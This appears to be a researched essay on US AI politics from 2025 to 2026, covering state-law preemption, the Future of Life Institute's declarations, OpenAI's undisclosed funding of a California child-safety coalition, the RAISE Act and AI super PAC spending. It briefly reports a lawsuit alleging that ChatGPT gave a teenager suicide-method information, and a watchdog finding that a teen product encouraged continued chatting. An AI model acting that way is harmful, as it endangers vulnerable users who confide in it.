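In November 2025, Trump and his technology allies made a second attempt to ban state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. The investor Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer". NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's reply that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters". UnHerd (2025) listed Gavin Newsom among the opponents, alongside DeSantis, Sanders and Bannon. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a state AI bill, but still wanted states to be free to pass their own AI laws.

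By early December, congressional leaders had left the ban out. Trump then bypassed Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to make some broadband money conditional on states not having them. This funding condition revived part of Cruz's mechanism.

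A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To block one, federal lawyers have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and states can sue if officials withhold money without authority from Congress. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a legislature from passing a law. The alliance had defeated the moratorium by finding four Republican senators to oppose it, but a president can issue an executive order, and the next president can revoke it, without a Senate vote.

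The order also called for a draft federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. Like Blackburn's compromise with Cruz, this exemption could satisfy parents' groups and social conservatives and leave safety organisations and unions without some of their strongest allies. Congress took up preemption again in 2026.

The division among Republicans persisted. In January 2026, a White House correspondent for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. Three of them, she said, were united against the technology investors who wanted to speed up development (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Tim Estes, the founder of a company that makes the internet safer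 for children, said that families' advocates start from human dignity, while populists want to protect blue-collar jobs. The two groups were allies against the investors but could want different laws.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried to get this alliance to support a specific demand. On 22 October 2025, it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The conservative broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Barack Obama. By July 2026, the statement listed 71,390 signatures.

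The statement is short enough that people with very different views can support it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text calls for a prohibition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", so a scientific consensus that they were safe might not satisfy him. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to building them without "clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests he might accept them under the right rules. Hardin (2026) quotes all three in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release.

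In their press release, the organisers defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", but on the statement's website they defined it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at "essentially all" of them. A law based on the first definition would stop development much earlier. The signatories also did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or how a government would enforce the ban against developers abroad.

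A poll the institute published with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

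### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute next tried to write a fuller programme. Tegmark invited about 90 people to a private meeting at a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026, after a trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organisers.

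The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said that corporate interests tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Excluding the industry probably made agreement easier, and 94% of those present approved even the least popular position. But the institute had chosen the guests, and they did not have to bargain with the companies that would oppose a bill.

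The institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Safety organisations got principles calling for off-switches for powerful systems, independent review of highly autonomous ones, and a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Parents' and faith groups got principles that children should be protected from manipulation and that AI should not replace family or religious community. Progressives got principles against monopolies and for shared prosperity. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or certain harms to children.

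*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's website lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, signed as an individual, although the industry had been left out of the drafting.

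Signing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits signatories to little. They agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and only the institute signed the preamble. This let a union and a conservative think tank endorse the same document without accepting every line, but legislators cannot tell from the list of signatories who would support a particular bill.

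The AFL-CIO Tech Institute used that freedom to publish its own supplement. The institute is part of the labour movement but separate from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions. The organisers at first wrongly named the AFL-CIO as a signatory. In the supplement, the institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and asks for stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research and development. None of the 33 principles mentions collective bargaining, which many conservative signatories would find hard to support.

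The "Shared Prosperity" principle has the same problem. It calls for people to share broadly in the benefits of AI but doesn't say whether through taxes, higher wages or public ownership. The declaration also calls for independent oversight with authority to prohibit dangerous systems, but doesn't say which body should have that authority. It doesn't mention preemption, the issue that first brought Bannon and the unions together, so it leaves open whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

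Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, saw the declaration as a way to keep different groups working together. Her union could press for child safety alone, she said, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions and religious organisations joined it. How the groups would pressure candidates remained unclear. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse politicians, so it planned to spend up to $8 million on issue advertisements in five states.

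### Independent allies or a front group?

The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of SB 1047, also helped start a group for people on the left and the right. In January 2026, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the organisation that became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the other. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors.

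In March, about 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a New York church hall. During the meeting, Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who called the group a Trojan horse for effective altruists trying to win over conservatives. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it a loan, which the group would repay from donations. Joe Allen, by then a senior fellow at Humans First, had criticised AI for years and written a book about it, and he denied that anyone had recruited him as a front.

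Allen's record supports his claim to be independent, and the people in the church hall were real. But a safety organisation paid to start the group, and a conservative who learns this from Sacks rather than from Humans First may trust the group less. The charge persisted into May, when the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement started by effective altruists. Safety organisations that want conservative allies would do better to disclose their support at the start, even if this makes some allies harder to recruit.

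Safety advocates also have to accept that their allies may care about other things. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Advocates can gain supporters by campaigning on jobs and relationships, but a law that addresses those concerns may not require anyone to test a frontier model.

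In May 2026, more than 60 conservative allies of Trump, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, asked him to require testing and government approval of powerful AI models before release, a demand close to the safety organisations' own (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Officials had already spent weeks drafting a weaker executive order in response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Under the order, companies could volunteer to have their models vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then lobbied Trump at the last minute, and he backed off the order.

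## What happens when an AI company funds a child-safety coalition

Critics attacked Humans First because a safety organisation had helped start it. OpenAI faced a similar problem in California in early 2026, when it funded a coalition of child-safety groups and some of them joined without knowing OpenAI was involved. The coalition grew out of a fight over AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate human conversation to provide company or entertainment.

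### From a veto to two ballot measures

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, sponsored AB 1064, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it. According to CalMatters' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, the bill would have let a company offer children a companion chatbot only if the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Developers can make harmful replies rarer but can't guarantee that a language model will never produce one, so the bill, read strictly, would have kept most chatbots away from children.

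Newsom gave this as his reason for vetoing it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he warned of an unintended "total ban" and promised to work on another bill the next year. He had just signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, a milder law that requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

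A week later, Common Sense filed a ballot initiative that reused much of AB 1064's wording, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reported. California voters can pass such a measure without the governor's signature.

OpenAI responded on 5 December with a rival measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025), which took most of its duties from SB 243 and would have added little to existing law. But legislators could have amended those rules only by a two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes, so a later bill like AB 1064 would have been harder to pass. Each initiative also provided that if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. Voters who approved both to get as much protection as possible might therefore have ended up with the weaker one.

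### What the January agreement contained

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, but OpenAI's lawyers had filed the text the day before as an amendment to OpenAI's own initiative. The table compares the joint measure with what each side had wanted. The details of Common Sense's position in the first column come from AB 1064.

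| | Common Sense (AB 1064 and its initiative) | OpenAI's initiative | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Company must reasonably determine that a user is not a child | None; extra duties only if the company knows the user is a minor | Company must estimate age, and use protective settings if it cannot |
| Companion chatbots | Not for children if foreseeably capable of certain harms | Suicide protocol, reminders every three hours, measures against sexually explicit material | "Reasonable measures" against emotional dependence and some romantic role play |
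| Liability | Harmed children and their parents can sue | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Critics said it would limit families' lawsuits |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation in AB 1064 | Private lawsuits, and yearly reports to a state office | Attorney general, with yearly independent audits |

The penalty figure comes from Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter AGs Continue Criticism of AI Chatbots* (2025). Common Sense gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026). OpenAI accepted audits at its own expense, limits on advertising to children, and duties towards users it only estimates to be minors.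 These duties probably added little burden, because OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT accounts the same month.

Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) was weaker than its announcement suggested. It required companies to assess and reduce "child safety risks", but defined these as severe harm, meaning significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A chatbot that left a child depressed and isolated but physically unhurt fell outside the definition. Separate clauses addressed eating disorders, sexual content and emotional dependence, but the measure listed emotional dependence among the statements that might lead a child to think the chatbot was human. A company could have argued that a chatbot was free to encourage emotional dependence as long as it openly called itself an AI.

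The advertising ban had a similar gap. It applied to cross-context behavioural advertising, which in California's privacy law means advertising based on what people do on other companies' services. It might not have stopped OpenAI from choosing advertisements based on a child's conversations with ChatGPT.

Two groups that had sponsored other AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent legislators a letter against the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that they objected to its narrow definition of harm, which they thought would shield companies from liability for harm to children's mental health. CITED's John Bennett was also alarmed that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it had worked with on earlier bills. He pointed out that voters would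 be locking in rules for a fast-changing technology, since any change would need two-thirds of the legislature.

Common Sense replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on children and AI, "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had presented the deal as strategic, saying he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children. Bennett did not see how the deal was strategic. He thought that advocates normally file a very strong initiative and use it as a threat while they negotiate with the legislature, and that Common Sense had traded that threat away.

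### Why a company wants parents beside it

Parents are credible on this subject because they see how their children use chatbots and usually have no money at stake in the rules. Bereaved parents are especially hard for legislators to dismiss. Maria Raine's son Adam, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. She and her husband sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about methods, and they told Congress about his death. When Raine campaigned for new legislation in Sacramento a year later, Bauer-Kahan said that parents in both parties want chatbots to be safe for their children (Los Angeles Times, *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide and these ‘guardrails’ are crucial*, 2026).

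OpenAI had reasons to want such allies. By March 2026, at least seven families were suing it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to the privacy organisation EPIC (2026). *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now*, an opinion article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argued that the partnership gave OpenAI "moral cover" and would burden smaller rivals with compliance costs. The joint text gives some support to the claim about costs. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, but this measure set no minimum size for providers, so a small start-up would also have had to pay for a yearly audit.

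A parents' group's support for a law is persuasive because people expect the group to reject a bad one. If the company the law regulates pays for the group's campaign, the group has another reason to support the law. Its support is then less persuasive, but only to people who know about the money, as with the sceptic in the earlier example who had a private stake.

### What the member groups were told

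After meeting critics in February, the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee, was meant to win support there for the same ideas. On 1 April, the San Francisco Standard reported that the coalition was "entirely funded" by OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* summarises the story and also cites a January Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act.

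The most detailed secondary account comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and has no particular expertise in Californian politics. It reports that three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the ballot initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared in the fine print of a flyer. In March, the coalition emailed groups asking them to endorse a list of general policies, such as age checks and limits on advertising to children. Many of these emails did not make OpenAI's funding clear. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its home page nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI.

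At least two groups left the coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", though not outright lies. Josh Golin of Fairplay, another children's group, learned about the funding beforehand and declined to join, saying he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it deals with children.

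*Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the nation's strongest child-safety law on AI. This doesn't explain why the emails left OpenAI out. Gizmodo hints at another motive by noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that provides age verification. That seems a weak explanation, because the joint measure let companies use their own age estimates or a signal from a phone's operating system.

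Astroturfing means presenting a campaign paid for by an interested party as independent public support. The January agreement was not astroturfing, because both parties put their names to it and the news reported that OpenAI was funding the measure. Journalists could also question both parties about the agreement and criticise its text.

The March outreach fits the definition. A small nonprofit that received an email about age checks had no particular reason to connect it with a ballot measure announced in January, and the coalition's website would not have helped it make the connection. The members were real organisations and may have sincerely agreed with the policies, but the groups that left or refused to join when they learned of OpenAI's involvement clearly considered that information important. The February case is less clear because the flyer named OpenAI, though only where few people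 would look. It is also unclear whether Common Sense approved the emails that used its name.

### The law that replaced the ballot measure

In March, EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. In early April, Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still listed it as cleared for signature gathering, but by then Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had taken up the issue in companion bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119.

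The April versions resembled the joint measure, with yearly risk assessments and independent audits, but were firmer in places. If a child expressed suicidal thoughts, a company would have to notify a parent with a linked account within 24 hours, rather than "in a timely manner" as under the joint measure. Public prosecutors could sue companies that broke the rules. A California Legislature committee analysis listed children's groups as supporting SB 1119 and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposing it. The analysis also described the bill as sponsored by its authors, so neither Common Sense nor OpenAI was its official sponsor.

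OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August (*Senate Bill 1119*, 2026). It claimed some credit for the bill, citing its "leadership" on the joint measure, and praised legislators for preserving teenagers' access to chatbots and features such as memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September with more than ten other online-safety bills. The law is called Adam's Law after Maria Raine's son, and she brought a photograph of him to the signing. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported the law that day.

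In its letter, OpenAI had cited its new product ChatGPT for Teens as proof that it already applied such protections. A month after the signing, a watchdog reported that the product still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting and lacked several of the promised safety features (Maxwell, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*). The independent audits in SB 1119 are therefore likely to matter more than OpenAI's endorsement of them.

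### Whether to take the money

The argument for a deal like Common Sense's rests on three claims:

1. The company's money lets advocates reach people they could not otherwise afford to reach.
2. A company that has publicly accepted a text will find it hard to oppose similar rules later.
3. A compromise that becomes law protects more children than a stronger proposal that fails.

The first is plausible. The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot, and $10 million comes to about $18 per signature. The deal also removed a dangerous opponent. Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a successful ballot measure exempting them from a California employment law.

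OpenAI opposed AB 1064 in 2025 and supported SB 1119 in 2026, which is consistent with the second claim. But the company might have supported SB 1119 without any deal, because the bill did not repeat the ban that had alarmed Newsom and OpenAI was facing lawsuits from bereaved families. OpenAI's promise also did not bind other companies. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

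The third claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. Newsom had promised in his veto message to develop a bill in 2026, so Common Sense had another possible route to a law besides the joint measure. The legislature did pass a law with audits and age checks, and legislators can amend it without the two-thirds vote that Bennett feared. But Steyer could not have counted on this in January, three months after losing to a veto.

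But Common Sense also accepted a narrow definition of harm, and groups that had campaigned beside it ended up campaigning against its measure. The secrecy also gave child-safety groups more reason to ask who pays for any coalition that approaches them, and they may now turn down honest ones. The money could have bought the same staff and advertising even if every email had named OpenAI, although fewer groups would probably have joined.

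Common Sense has been open about other industry funding. It says Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help fund its Youth AI Safety Institute, and that the institute alone decides its standards and evaluations (Common Sense Media). OpenAI also publicly pledged $2 million in November 2026 for research on AI and children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Disclosed grants can still influence their recipients, but parents and legislators can at least take them into account.

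### Child safety and catastrophic risk

Campaigns for child safety could displace rules on catastrophic risk if legislators pass a chatbot law and then feel they have dealt with AI. The best test would be a bill that contained both, because legislators would have to decide which part to give up. California kept the subjects in separate bills, and Newsom signed bills on each. His office's list of new laws in October 2025 included both SB 53 and SB 243 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and in September 2026 he signed the AI auditing bills one day before Adam's Law. Nothing in this record suggests that one subject crowded out the other, but it can't show how much of legislators' time and attention each took.

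Child-safety advocates also won the independent audits in SB 1119 that AI safety organisations had lost when legislators removed them from SB 53. If chatbot audits prove workable, opponents will find it harder to argue that audits of frontier models are impractical, and auditing firms will have paying customers. But the audits will reveal little about catastrophic risk, because checking how a chatbot answers a distressed 15-year-old does not show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

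Child-safety work seems more likely to displace work on frontier-model regulation when companies bargain. OpenAI could comply with much of the joint measure by changing its product for teenagers. Another initiative proposed for the same ballot would have threatened its main business, because it would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of models it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. A company in that position has good reason to make a deal with parents but not with AI safety organisations. Parents' groups that already have their law may then be less willing to spend time on a bill about frontier models.

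## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent on the 2026 elections

In 2025, New York passed the second state law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and a super PAC funded mainly by AI investors spent about $8 million to stop him. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than twice as much to help him. Both sides also spent heavily in other races across the country.

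Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. The version the legislature passed in June was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for the rest of the year. She proposed to replace nearly all of it with a text modelled on California's, but legislators resisted. She signed the bill on 19 December, days before it would have died unsigned, on condition that legislators amend it in the new year.

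| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
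| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The amended law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, much as California's law does. New York is stricter on a few points besides the reporting deadline. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail" and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law that Hochul signed. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

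### How Leading the Future is built

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, started in August 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), it received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Smaller donors to its network included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, and the Brockmans gave as individuals. But the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

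Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the main committee had paid out about $52 million by early November. This included $20 million to Think Big, a committee that supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, a committee that supports Republicans. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that runs issue advertising and does not have to name its donors. It has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

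Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake raised a very large fund, punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. It spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is a former Fairshake spokesman.

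The method relies on other legislators' fear of becoming the next target. But Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was already growing in both parties. A politician attacked by the AI industry might therefore win many voters' support for having opposed it, which a politician attacked by Fairshake could not expect for opposing the crypto industry.

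### Why the advertisements leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI. In Texas, affiliates of Public First, Leading the Future's main opponent, also ran separate advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat without mentioning AI.

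A super PAC can earn a legislator's gratitude by helping her win, so it advertises on whatever issues her voters already care about. In 2026, AI was rarely one of them. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although it had risen more than any other (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future had another reason not to mention AI, since most voters with an opinion on its donors' product distrusted it.

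These advertisements hide the donors' aims from voters and make the election results weaker evidence of what voters think about AI policy. For example, a Utah Democrat who voted for McAdams because he had opposed Trump was not expressing a view on preemption.

There were exceptions, mostly from Public First. It ran an advertisement telling New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". It also advertised for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, and cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Leading the Future also paid for advertisements supporting Donalds, so the two networks either disagreed about what he would do or both hoped to influence it.

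### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Gold (2025) also reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had started its own super PAC, partly to resist state rules.

Public First resembles its opponent, except that it has a nonprofit, Public First Action, at the top. The nonprofit funds a bipartisan super PAC and two affiliates, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Donors can therefore give to the nonprofit without being named, and their money can still reach a super PAC. By the spring, at least $5.5 million had reached a super PAC this way, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

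Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed AI safeguards. Anthropic had barred the gift from being used to influence federal elections, but many news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. The company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors (Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, because looking like a match for Leading the Future could attract donors and reassure politicians. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, its announcement stated the restriction clearly.

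The money for campaigns came from other sources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The rest came from anonymous donors to the nonprofit and from named individuals, several of whom Transformer linked to effective altruism and the AI safety community.

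Guardrails Alliance is newer and much smaller. Two Democratic operatives started this super PAC in June 2026, with support from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, to oppose Leading the Future. It was more willing than Public First to attack candidates, and spent over $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez.

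### The Bores primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided who would represent it. Bores campaigned for independent safety tests of frontier models, mandatory reporting and a possible kill switch. His main rival was Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman. Most of the sums below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

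| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Elect Lasher | At least $10 million |

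NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million. Sledge found from federal filings that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which fits the lower figure better.

Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Many Democrats dislike Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement, and Bores said he left because of that work. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors. The advertisements also criticised the support Bores had from rival super PACs.

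Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 34% or 35%. He had been the favourite all along, so his win doesn't show that the $8 million of attacks on Bores worked. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed Lasher, his former protégé, and so did Hochul, for whom Lasher had been policy director. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10% and Lasher's at 61%. By the day before the vote, after months of attacks by Leading the Future, Bores's chances had risen to 31% and Lasher's to 68%.

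Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. They drew national attention to a little-known assemblyman and brought in money from people who wanted the industry to fail. Without them, he would probably have had much less publicity and far less than $19 million in outside support.

It is just as hard to show that the $19 million helped. Bores was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, and the gap was four points or less in polls in May. Much of the supporting money arrived towards the end, yet he lost by four or five points. Either the late advertisements did little, or they kept him from falling further behind. His financial advantage was also smaller than the AI groups' spending suggests, because the $8 million spent against him and Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher together almost equalled what his supporters spent.

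Bores may have lost for reasons that had little to do with AI, such as Lasher's endorsements. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he doubted AI was a top priority for voters. Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry might not ruin a candidate.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Both AI networks claimed successes, and NDTV Profit reported these totals a few days later:

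| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Success rate | 59% | 85% |

Two of the races in which Leading the Future had a candidate were still undecided at the time.

Federal filings account for only part of these sums. In the records Koltai examined just before the election, about $28 million had reached Public First's two party affiliates. The rest of the $63 million may include issue advertising, which the nonprofit can pay for itself, gifts to other committees, and last-minute spending. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries, according to UA.News, and $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Those amounts add up to about $35 million,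 so the group's $54 million total probably also includes later spending and costs other than congressional advertisements. The two totals are too uncertain to show which side spent more to persuade voters.

The success rates are even more misleading because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 40% chance. Even if its money had no effect, about 41 would be expected to win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2), which is how many did. If Public First's 17 candidates had all been in even races, there would have been about a 31% chance of ten or more winning. I invented these probabilities to show why neither group's success rate measures its influence.

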